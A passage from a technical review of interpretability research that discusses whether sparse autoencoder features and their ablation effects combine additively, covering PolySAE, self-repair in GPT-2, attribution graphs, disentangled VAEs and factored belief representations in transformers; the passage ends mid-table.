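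For the test on real text, they wrote 200 sequences that begin with a sentence like "This is a shovel" and add adjectives one at a time, up to five. They measured, only at the noun's position, the share of its original dictionary features that were no longer active. This share was typically between 20% and 60%. It increased with the number of adjectives, though the first one usually had the largest effect. It also increased with depth, and in later layers a single adjective switched off about half of the features. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

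Bolik and colleagues then applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers to check whether the missing features had been active there. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the missing features had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have already used these features before the layer under study, but that doesn't explain the other 40%.

They also looked at the encoder's scores before the sparsity rule was applied. A score near zero means the activations hardly point in the feature's direction, while a strongly negative score means something pushes them the opposite way. Of the missing features that had been active earlier, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all had strongly negative scores, and GPT-2 showed no clear pattern.

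Absorption could explain part of the loss, if a more specific feature replaces the general one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma, which should have less absorption, lost features at rates similar to the others. This argument isn't conclusive, because the other types of autoencoder were trained on other language models. Matryoshka autoencoders also have more hedging, which might offset the benefit of less absorption.

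Interference is another possible explanation, since adding the features for "yellow" could accidentally push the score for a "shovel" feature below its threshold. To test this, the researchers added random combinations of dictionary directions, each as long as the original vector, to the noun's activations. With positive strengths, these combinations switched off a similar share of features to real adjectives in some layers, but mainly in the early and middle layers of the Gemma models, whereas real adjectives had more effect in later layers. In the other three models, random combinations switched off many features whether the strengths were positive or negative, although real adjectives had similar effects in all the models. Interference probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the pattern.

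Some of the missing features may have been unrelated to shovels. A model's activations on a noun contain information about the preceding words, so a feature for "noun directly after an article" should disappear when an adjective comes in between. That would fit the large effect of the first adjective. The measure also counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. In TopK autoencoders, such as the one for GPT-2, a new feature can become active only if another drops out, so some loss of features is unavoidable.

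The 20–60% figure shows that people can't predict a phrase's active dictionary features by combining the sets for its parts, even though this works well on artificial data with independent features. It doesn't measure how much the model forgets about the noun.

### A decoder with products

PolySAE, the autoencoder that Koromilas and colleagues developed, adds the missing terms to the decoder. The encoder stays the same, so each dictionary feature still has a linear score. The reconstruction becomes

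x̂ = d₀ + sum of zᵢdᵢ + sum of zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + sum of zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

The second sum runs over pairs of features and the third over triples. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add the direction for the brand, which neither feature adds alone.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs. Storing a separate direction for each pair would take about 100 billion numbers for GPT-2 Small. PolySAE instead computes 64 weighted sums of the strengths, squares each sum and multiplies it by a learned direction. If one of the sums is p·z₁ + q·z₂, its square is

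p²z₁² + 2pq·z₁z₂ + q²z₂²

The middle term is the product that the standard decoder lacks. Cubing the sums gives products of three features in the same way. For GPT-2, these additions increase the autoencoder's size by only about 3%. The outer terms of the square also let a single feature's contribution grow nonlinearly with its strength, so an advantage over the standard decoder may not come from interactions alone.

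Koromilas and colleagues compared the two decoders on four language models, using three kinds of sparsity rule or training for each. To see how well the dictionaries captured known properties, they picked the single most informative dictionary feature for each property and trained a classifier on it. The table shows averages over the three kinds of autoencoder:

| Model | Standard, F1 | PolySAE, F1 | Standard, reconstruction error | PolySAE, reconstruction error |
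|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 1.62 | 1.66 |

The F1 score rose by about 8 points on average, but by only 3 points on Gemma, the largest model. Much of the improvement comes from concentrating information in fewer features. When the classifier could use five features instead of one, the average advantage shrank to between 5 and 6 points, and the standard dictionary was 7 points better for the TopK autoencoder on Gemma.

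Koromilas and colleagues tested whether PolySAE's product terms merely reflect which features often occur together. They compared each pair's weight in the decoder with the number of times both features were active, and found a correlation of only 0.06. They report a correlation of 0.82 for the standard autoencoder, but that figure uses the covariance of the features' strengths, not a decoder weight. A high value is expected there because covariance depends heavily on how often two features are active together. The 0.06 is more informative, since it rules out that the decoder simply gives more weight to frequent pairs. It doesn't show that the weights capture meaning, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

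The evidence that a product of two features represents their combined concept is mixed. The product of "star" and "coffee" was active on "Starbucks", and the product of "secret" and "WikiLeaks" was active on the title "WikiSecrets". But when GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 pairs by how well their contexts matched the combined concept, only 12% (8,550 pairs) scored above 0.9.

In a steering experiment, the researchers added the directions for two single features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether the combined concept became a more likely next word. For "Canada" and "oil", PolySAE's directions led to the Keystone XL pipeline. They did better than the standard dictionary's directions for 21 of 27 concepts. Because the steering used only the sum of the two directions and not the products, this suggests that PolySAE learns better directions for single features.

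### The same reconstruction without the combination

PolySAE's product terms hardly changed the reconstruction error. A standard decoder is a PolySAE decoder with all the product terms set to zero, so adding products can't raise the best possible error. Yet in 12 comparisons, PolySAE's error was lower in three, equal in two and slightly higher in seven. If standard dictionaries were failing to rebuild many combinations, the products should have helped more.

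The Starbucks example shows how a standard dictionary can do without them:

| Text | Activations | Active in a standard dictionary | Active with a product term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | s | "star" | "star" |
| Coffee | c | "coffee" | "coffee" |
| Starbucks | s + c + b | "Starbucks" | "star", "coffee" and their product |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three texts perfectly. The standard one is sparser, with one active feature for Starbucks instead of two, so it would have a lower loss under the usual training objective. But only the other dictionary shows that Starbucks combines two features and adds something to them. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has found the parts from which the model builds its concepts.

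PolySAE's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Interactions between dictionary features might contribute too little to the activations to affect the error, or 64 shared products (128 in the larger models) might be too few to represent them. The smaller advantage with five features also suggests that standard dictionaries contain much of the same information, spread over more features.

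Other products do reduce the error. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and Gauderis, 2026) reports systematic improvements with dictionary features that are quadratic functions of the activations. These features multiply the raw activations, while PolySAE multiplies features that a linear encoder has already found. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the weekday circle, the quadratic feature (u·x)² + (v·x)² has the same value everywhere on the circle, so one feature can cover all seven days. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) explains that adding such features together can describe more complicated shapes, such as cones. Quadratic features also behave less like familiar detectors, since they can be negative, have no sharp boundary between on and off, and give the same value for x and −x.

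Someone could in principle search a finished standard dictionary for hidden combinations, but the search would be large and its results ambiguous. Subtracting the directions for "star" and "coffee" from the one for "Starbucks", each scaled to its usual strength, would leave b. If nothing remained, the compound would be just a sum, like the red triangle. A dictionary with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and each would have to be compared with every possible compound. Absorption and hedging also mix other features into the directions, so a remainder could come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

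## Whether the effects of internal features add up

A sparse dictionary describes activations as a sum of features, but the model's later layers apply nonlinear functions to that sum. Suppose features A and B each add 1 to the input of a neuron. If the neuron outputs only the part of its input above 1, it gives 0 for either feature alone and 1 for both, so it computes AND. If its output instead levels off at 1, it gives 1 for either feature alone or for both, so it computes OR. Two features can therefore add in the activations and still interact in their effect on behaviour.

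### Removing one part at a time

Researchers usually ablate an internal feature or component to find out what it does, and see how the output changes. They mostly ablate one part at a time, which is misleading for both gates. In the table's first three columns of numbers, A and B both start on, and the numbers show how much the output falls. In the last column, both start off, and the numbers show how much the output rises when only A is turned on.

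| Output | Without A | Without B | Without both | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the AND gate, each input gets credit for the whole output, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the output is only 1. In the OR gate, removing either input alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

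GPT-2 Small contains a well-known case that resembles an OR gate. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer here is "Mary", and on average the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one. They traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and three of them, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output.

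Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, now known as backup name movers, had taken over, though they normally do little to move the name.

The discovery led them to a stricter test. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. The circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so they tested random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets found by a step-by-step search for the worst case. Random sets and whole classes showed only small discrepancies between the circuit and the model. The search found sets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and most of these sets mixed heads with different functions.

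Matching the model's normal output is a much weaker test. A smaller circuit with no backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which came within 0.46.

### Finding the backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effects in this circuit are from adding up. In their setup, removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 out of 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

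They also proved that choosing a better score would not solve the problem alone. Suppose a backup is completely inactive until the main component fails. In the intact model, its activation, its ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to it can all be identical to those of a component that never does anything. No score that uses only these measurements, one component at a time, can distinguish the two.

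Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, removing B changes nothing while A is present, but lowers the output by 1 once A is gone. They show that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed components, including pairs, triples and larger groups. The method doesn't measure each interaction separately, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

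On GPT-2 Small, this method found the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC was only about 0.40, so the result depended on removing the right heads.

This means someone must already know the main components. The sum can also hide interactions that cancel each other out. A backup that works when one name mover is missing, but not when all three are, would show no growth.

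Another approach combines removing parts with restoring them. As the table above shows, removal detects the inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate, while restoring one input to a run with both off does the reverse. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to classify the connections in a circuit as AND if only removal detected them, OR if only restoration did, and "ADDER" if both did.

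In GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. The proportions of the three types are less informative because they depended heavily on the search method. Sorting connections into these types also requires the two searches to keep about the same number of connections; otherwise, ADDER connections are misclassified.

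The sorting rule would also misclassify an XOR as an ADDER, although its inputs' effects don't add. When both inputs are on, removing either one changes the output, and when both are off, restoring either one changes it too.

### Compensation without a switch

Backups are one form of self-repair, where later parts of a model make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when a layer of attention heads was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda then tested individual heads on ordinary text in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

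Researchers compared an attention head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the fall in that logit after the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair. It was usually partial and varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes it was so large that the model did better without the head.

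Part of the self-repair comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose three components write (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the logit is the first number of their sum divided by the sum's length. The sum is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the logit is 0.8, and each of the first two components contributes 0.4. Removing one of them leaves (2, 3), which has length of about 3.6, so the logit is 0.55. It drops by only 0.25, rather than 0.4, because dividing by a smaller number amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to this effect.

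Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the rest doesn't involve anything switching on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons.

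Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded to the neurons' signal, and their responses were nearly linear. Most of these (52) were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which already counteract the signal in the intact model. When the signal weakens, they counteract it less, which looks like repair. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also behaved as counterweights.

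A small example shows how this makes ablations misleading. A source sends a signal of 1 to the output, and a counterweight reads the signal and subtracts 0.6 times its value:

| Removed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | |
| Source | 0 | −0.4 |
| Counterweight | 1 | +0.6 |
| Both | 0 | −0.4 |

The separate changes add up to +0.2, but removing both parts changes the output by −0.4. Every step in this example is linear, but the effects don't add because removing the source also removes the counterweight's input. Ablations of components in different layers can therefore interact even without nonlinearity.

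A component whose contribution changes linearly with the signal can also look dormant. If it contributes 0.5 − 0.5 × signal, it adds 0 at full signal and 0.5 once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues' account is thus compatible with the discovery of backups that seemed to do nothing. However, the responses are linear only between a neuron's normal value and its value for the opposite answer, and they level off beyond that. In the models with two main neurons, weakening both a little also had more effect than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone, since either neuron can carry part of the signal when the other is weakened.

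Some circuits have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, from four models and then searched for another. The search found no compact replacement, but there could still be redundancy spread over many connections.

### The additivity residual

These studies show that effects sometimes don't add up, but they don't show how much this matters for a typical prediction about dictionary features. Ma, Mei and Sala measured that directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

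For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary features at one layer and one position in the text. They removed random subsets of these features, giving each feature an even chance of staying. To remove a feature, they subtracted its strength times its direction from the activations. This left the rest of the activations unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. They then ran the remaining layers and measured the behaviour of interest, for example as the difference between two logits.

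Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which they tried 384 per prompt. They used 256 to fit an additive model, with a constant and one effect per feature, and 128 to test it. Their measure, which I will call the additivity residual, is

(average squared error of the best additive prediction) / (variance of the output over the subsets)

This is the share of the variance that individual effects leave unexplained. When each input is independently on half the time, it is 1/3 for AND and 1 for XOR. It is zero if the later layers act as a weighted sum plus a constant on the tested activations. Estimates from test subsets are slightly too high on average because they include the error from fitting the effects to a limited sample.

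The median residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour that Ma and colleagues tested. At the later layers they used for their main comparison, it was small:

| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling facts | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
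| Indirect objects ("Mary") | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

The sum of individual effects explained roughly 92–98% of the variance. The fit was generally worse at earlier layers, probably because features there pass through more nonlinear steps before they reach the output. For copying a name in Mistral, the residual was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24, and for comparing numbers in Llama it was 32% at layer 8. But for copying in Llama, the residual rose from 20% at layer 8 to 26% at layer 27.

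Ma and colleagues tested whether any set of directions would have worked as well as dictionary features. They rewrote the 16 contributions as 16 mixtures of them, which had the same total and covered the same space. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.0218 for dictionary features and 0.1196 for the mixtures. Dictionary features had the lower residual in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours, though the difference was tiny for comparing numbers in Mistral (0.0646 against 0.0656).

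This is good evidence for dictionary features, but some of their advantage could come from their unequal strengths. If one feature were much stronger than the other 15, the output would depend almost entirely on whether that feature was present, and any function of a single on/off feature is additive. Mixing would spread the strong feature over all 16 vectors, so the same nonlinearity would appear as interactions between them.

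A small residual can still lead to wrong conclusions. For indirect objects in Gemma, predictions based only on individual effects were wrong about whether removing a subset would raise or lower the score in about 13% of tests. Adding an effect for each of the 120 pairs reduced this to 5%. Across the 18 combinations, adding pair effects raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pair effects with 120 randomly chosen three-way effects didn't work as well, so the improvement wasn't just due to having more terms.

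The residual also measures something that reconstruction error doesn't. In a comparison of six autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, prompts with a higher residual tended to have more errors about the direction of a change, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43. For reconstruction error, the correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01.

The low residuals do not prove that interactions hardly matter. The experiment covers only the 16 strongest features, and the residual tends to grow as more are included. On the number-comparison task in Gemma 3 1B, the residual rose from 4.6% with six features to 8.7% with 20. Each test also changes only one layer and position, so the model may still get the same information from elsewhere in the text.

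Using random subsets also affects the result. If any one of ten features is enough for a behaviour, a random subset leaves out all ten only once in 1,024 times. Their redundancy would barely affect the total variance, even though someone trying to remove the behaviour would need to know about it. Random subsets also remove half the features on average, which is a large change. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

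### Combined steering

People also use dictionary features for steering. Ma and colleagues tested whether the effects of 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B add up. The directions were meant to improve answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The researchers measured Llama's accuracy on 1,400 questions for each of 1,024 combinations of directions. They fitted their models for predicting this accuracy on half of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

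| Prediction from | Variance unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 64% | 0.59 |
| Individual and pair effects | 39% | 0.78 |

Testing each direction separately and combining the best ones would therefore predict the result only roughly. Individual effects left 92% unexplained in chemistry and 22% in engineering. Adding pairs reduced the unexplained share to 57% in chemistry but increased it from 77% to 93% in law. A model with pairs can easily overfit, because it has 137 coefficients but only 100 questions per subject and 512 combinations to fit.

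These results contrast sharply with those of the removal experiments, but the two tests differ in more than the kind of intervention. The steering directions were in 16 different layers, from 12 to 30, while the removed features were all in one layer. Steering was also measured by accuracy rather than by a logit difference, and accuracy adds a threshold of its own. Suppose a wrong answer's logit is 1 higher than the right answer's, and two directions each reduce that gap by 0.6. Neither direction changes the answer alone, but together they do, so effects that add in the logits form an AND in accuracy.

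The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a smaller run with 384 combinations, the share that individual effects left unexplained was 78% for all 16 directions and 26% for six of them. Individual effects often predict well what features already present in late activations contribute, but testing a combination of many steering directions directly is safer.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

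Another way to deal with nonlinearity is to freeze it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which show how features lead to one another and finally to an output on a particular prompt. To make the effects between features linear, they change the model in three steps:

1. They replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output instead of rebuilding its input.
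2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, at their values for the prompt.
3. They do the same with the numbers that normalization divides by.

They also add error terms so that the altered model gives the same output as the original on that prompt. Each feature's score before its threshold is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, text tokens and error terms. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.

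The sum is exact only for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere. Even near that point, the arrows don't show what happens when a feature crosses its threshold. Suppose a feature receives 1 from A and 1 from B. The arrows are the same whether its threshold is 1.5 or 0.5. At 1.5, removing either input switches the feature off, as in an AND gate, while at 0.5 it stays on at reduced strength, more like an OR gate.

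Interactions can also take the form of extra features. In a model that adds numbers, a feature that sums separate contributions from the two numbers can't be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, for the same reason that a linear probe can't compute XOR. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has intermediate features for such combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The graph includes these features, but a reader has to recognise that each one represents a combination.

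Freezing attention leaves out more. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" reached the output, but not why the model attended to that word. When the model answers B to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model recognised the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues say that such cases can make their graphs "essentially useless".

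By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behaviour. For instance, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when Claude recognises a name. A graph of only active features wouldn't show this suppression.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence a graph predicted between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. In a broader comparison, the altered and original models responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew over further layers. The altered model could get the sizes of the effects badly wrong, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalization. When they checked individual graphs, they also kept attention patterns fixed, so those checks couldn't reveal effects through attention.

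A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. A head decides how much one position attends to another by computing a score from the activations at both. The score multiplies the two sets of activations, so if each is a sum of features, the main part of the score is

sum over all pairs of features: (strength at the attending position) × (strength at the other position) × (weight for the pair)

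The missing explanation therefore consists of pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from the "Sally" side of this calculation, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

This takes many more terms, since a single head has 10,000 feature pairs if 100 features are active at each of two positions. The attention a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions, and the method doesn't automatically identify which of those positions matter. Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders to keep track of individual heads, so effects through feed-forward blocks were no longer linear.

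Changing the model's answer required intervening on about 3–10% of all attention heads, probably because other heads compensated. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns reduced the number needed by more than half.

Freezing attention remains common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing attention makes the direct effects exact but leaves out how features change attention patterns. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building attribution graphs, still freezes attention and describes explaining attention as an important next step.

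## Models and test data built from independent parts

The methods described so far explain a finished model as a sum of parts. Researchers also assume independent parts when they design models, predict what a model's activations should look like, or make artificial data to test explanation methods. In these cases, the assumption is about the process that generates the data. A factorized generator is a process whose hidden state consists of parts that evolve independently. For example, a harbour might broadcast one code word a day, with a different word for each combination of three kinds of weather and four states of the tide. Weather and tide each follow their own rules, but a listener hears only the 12 words and has to work out that two processes produce them.

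### Image models with independent latents

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) were built on the independence assumption years before anyone looked for it in language models. A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the image from them. It can also produce new images by drawing latents from a fixed distribution, the prior, and decoding them. The latents are statistically independent under the usual prior, and training pushes the latents of real images towards this prior. Researchers hoped this would produce a disentangled representation, in which each latent represents one property of the scene, such as an object's size or colour.

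Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, explain why this fails when the properties are correlated. In their example, one latent represents foot length and another represents body height. Because the prior draws them independently, the VAE will produce short people with huge feet far more often than they occur in the data. A VAE that matches the data therefore can't give each property its own latent. They prove that if the prior is independent and the true properties are not, a perfect match to the data requires entangled latents. The proof holds for any smooth, invertible relation between properties and latents.

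Suppose height and foot length are each scaled to have a variance of 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum has a variance of 3.6, their difference has a variance of 0.4, and the two are independent. A VAE can therefore match the data with one latent for overall size and another for how large the feet are relative to height.

Träuble and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained 2,880 VAEs of six types on artificial images in which two properties were correlated to varying degrees. Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two properties in the latents:

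| Correlated pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two data sets. Standard disentanglement scores, which cover all properties at once, did not reveal it.

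The mixed latents still contained the information. One of the VAEs could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression on the two mixed latents lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one property often separated the properties perfectly, even when they were strongly correlated.

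Later methods replaced the independence assumption with weaker ones. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass, but a cow can stand on sand. For each pair of latents, the method forms all combinations of the values in a batch of images, finds the combination farthest from its nearest match among the real images' latents, and penalises that distance. This improved a standard disentanglement score by up to 61% over ordinary VAEs.

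In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) use the same assumption in another way. They swap latents between two images and train the network so that the mixture decodes to a realistic image. For properties of a whole scene, each latent must come from exactly one of the images, because otherwise a face could have two noses.

Even the weaker assumption fails for hierarchical features such as "short" and "starts with S", because having the first without the second is impossible, not just rare.

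A third option is to require independence only once some other information is known. In *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, Hu and Chen (2026) give the example of recognising activities from people's movements. "Walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and some people do much more of one than the other. Forcing the representation of the activity to be independent of the person would erase the difference between the two kinds of walking, which helps to tell walking from running. Their method looks for such subtypes and enforces independence only within each. Across seven data sets, it was 7.8% more accurate on average than the best competing method.

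### Why separate tracking can be enough

Conditional independence is also central to recent work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A model can predict the next token better by inferring the hidden state of the process that produced the text. The text usually doesn't fully determine that state, so the best the model can do is assign a probability to each possible state. Researchers call these probabilities a belief. With d possible states, a belief has d − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1.

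Suppose the hidden state consists of two switches, A and B, each up or down. A joint representation encodes the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three dimensions. A factored representation encodes only the probability that A is up and the probability that B is up, which takes two dimensions. If the switches are independent, these two numbers determine all four probabilities. For example, if A is up with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6, both are up with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

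A new token changes the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each combination by how likely that combination was to produce the token, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If, for every token, this likelihood is a number that depends only on A times a number that depends only on B, independent beliefs stay independent and each can be updated without the other. If the switches also change over time, those changes must split in the same way. Conditional independence here means that these conditions hold, and it allows one part to influence another as long as the tokens reveal the influence.

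Now suppose the token reveals only whether the switches match. After "match", the switches are either both up or both down, each with probability 1/2. A factored representation would store 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, the same as before the token arrived. It would lose everything the token revealed, just as scores for single features miss XOR.

Most losses are smaller. Suppose a token reports both switches correctly half of the time and is otherwise a random one of the four possible reports. The switches start out independent and equally likely to be up or down, and the token reports "up, up":

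| Combination | True probability | From the factored representation |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 10/16 | 9/16 |
| Only A up | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| Only B up | 2/16 | 3/16 |
| Both down | 2/16 | 1/16 |

The probabilities are close, but the difference matters if A later turns out to be down. The report must then have been random, so the probability that B is up falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The factored representation would leave it at 3/4.

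### Five factors in about 11 dimensions

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of representation transformers learn. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations had its own token. The transformer received only the token numbers, with no indication that each token stood for five symbols.

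A joint representation of the five states has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored one needs two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. To compare these predictions with the activations, Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance. By this measure, the joint representation would need 135 dimensions and the factored one 10.

The untrained network needed about 100 dimensions. During training, the number fell below 10, then rose and levelled off at 11. A linear map from the activations accurately recovered the belief about each process. The five sets of directions were also close to perpendicular, since their separate dimensions added up to 14 and together they spanned 12.

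The main model had only 120 activations per position, so it had no room for the joint representation. A version with 480 activations gave similar results, so factoring wasn't just a response to lack of space. The researchers also tried a chain in which each process depended on the outputs of those before it. Conditional independence still held, and the transformer still learned a factored representation.

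The separation began before the first layer, in the table that turns tokens into vectors. This table had about 12 important dimensions, the number needed to encode each process's symbols separately, with two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. This breaks conditional independence for the same reason as in the unreliable report example, so the factored representation loses information. The transformers still learned it, and at every noise level their activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they slowly expanded as the models learned to use the correlations.

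The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in tendency to factor. Another explanation is that the separate states account for most of what is predictable, so the model learns them first and the correlations later. The dimension counts fit both explanations. They also exclude the last 5% of the variance, where weak correlations could be stored without affecting the count.

### When the model itself leaves out the interaction

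In these noisy runs, an explanation that treats the five processes separately can be right at one point in training and wrong at another. Soon after the collapse to 10 dimensions, the transformer seems to represent only the separate beliefs. An explanation with no interactions would then describe the representation correctly, and the model would predict less well than it could. Later, the same five linear maps might still recover the five beliefs, but the additional dimensions would contain correlations that none of the maps captures. The explanation would then miss the interaction, which a better explanation method could find only at this later stage.

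These cases are hard to distinguish by testing the model's behaviour. In the example with the unreliable report, one could add evidence that A is down and check whether the predicted probability for B falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If it does, the model can use the correlation, but the activations at the position under study may not contain it, because attention lets the model use the earlier token to compute the consequence when the new evidence arrives.

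Storing processes separately doesn't guarantee that their effects add. With five independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per process, so the effects of the processes add in the logits but multiply in the probabilities. Within each process, the two dimensions describe a single belief, and treating them as unrelated features would miss its shape.

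### Agents that influence one another

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beliefs in Feedback* that a model doesn't have to represent two agents jointly, even if they constantly react to each other. Each agent in their setup has a hidden state, receives the other's actions and responds with its own. If a sequence contains all the actions, it contains everything that passes between the agents, so someone reading it can update the belief about each agent separately, provided that the two hidden states were independent at the start. The best representation of interacting parts of the world therefore doesn't have to include an interaction between them.

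They trained transformers on such sequences and recovered both agents' beliefs with linear maps. To test whether the models used these beliefs, they replaced the part of the activations that encodes one agent's belief with the corresponding part from another sequence. In the main experiment, this swap moved the prediction about 98% of the way to the correct one for the new belief. The method didn't work well for some of the processes they tried.

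In a larger experiment, several agents passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. The table shows the number of dimensions that each representation could need at most, and how many the joint one would need for 95% of the variance:

| Agents | Factored, maximum | Joint, maximum | Joint, 95% of variance |
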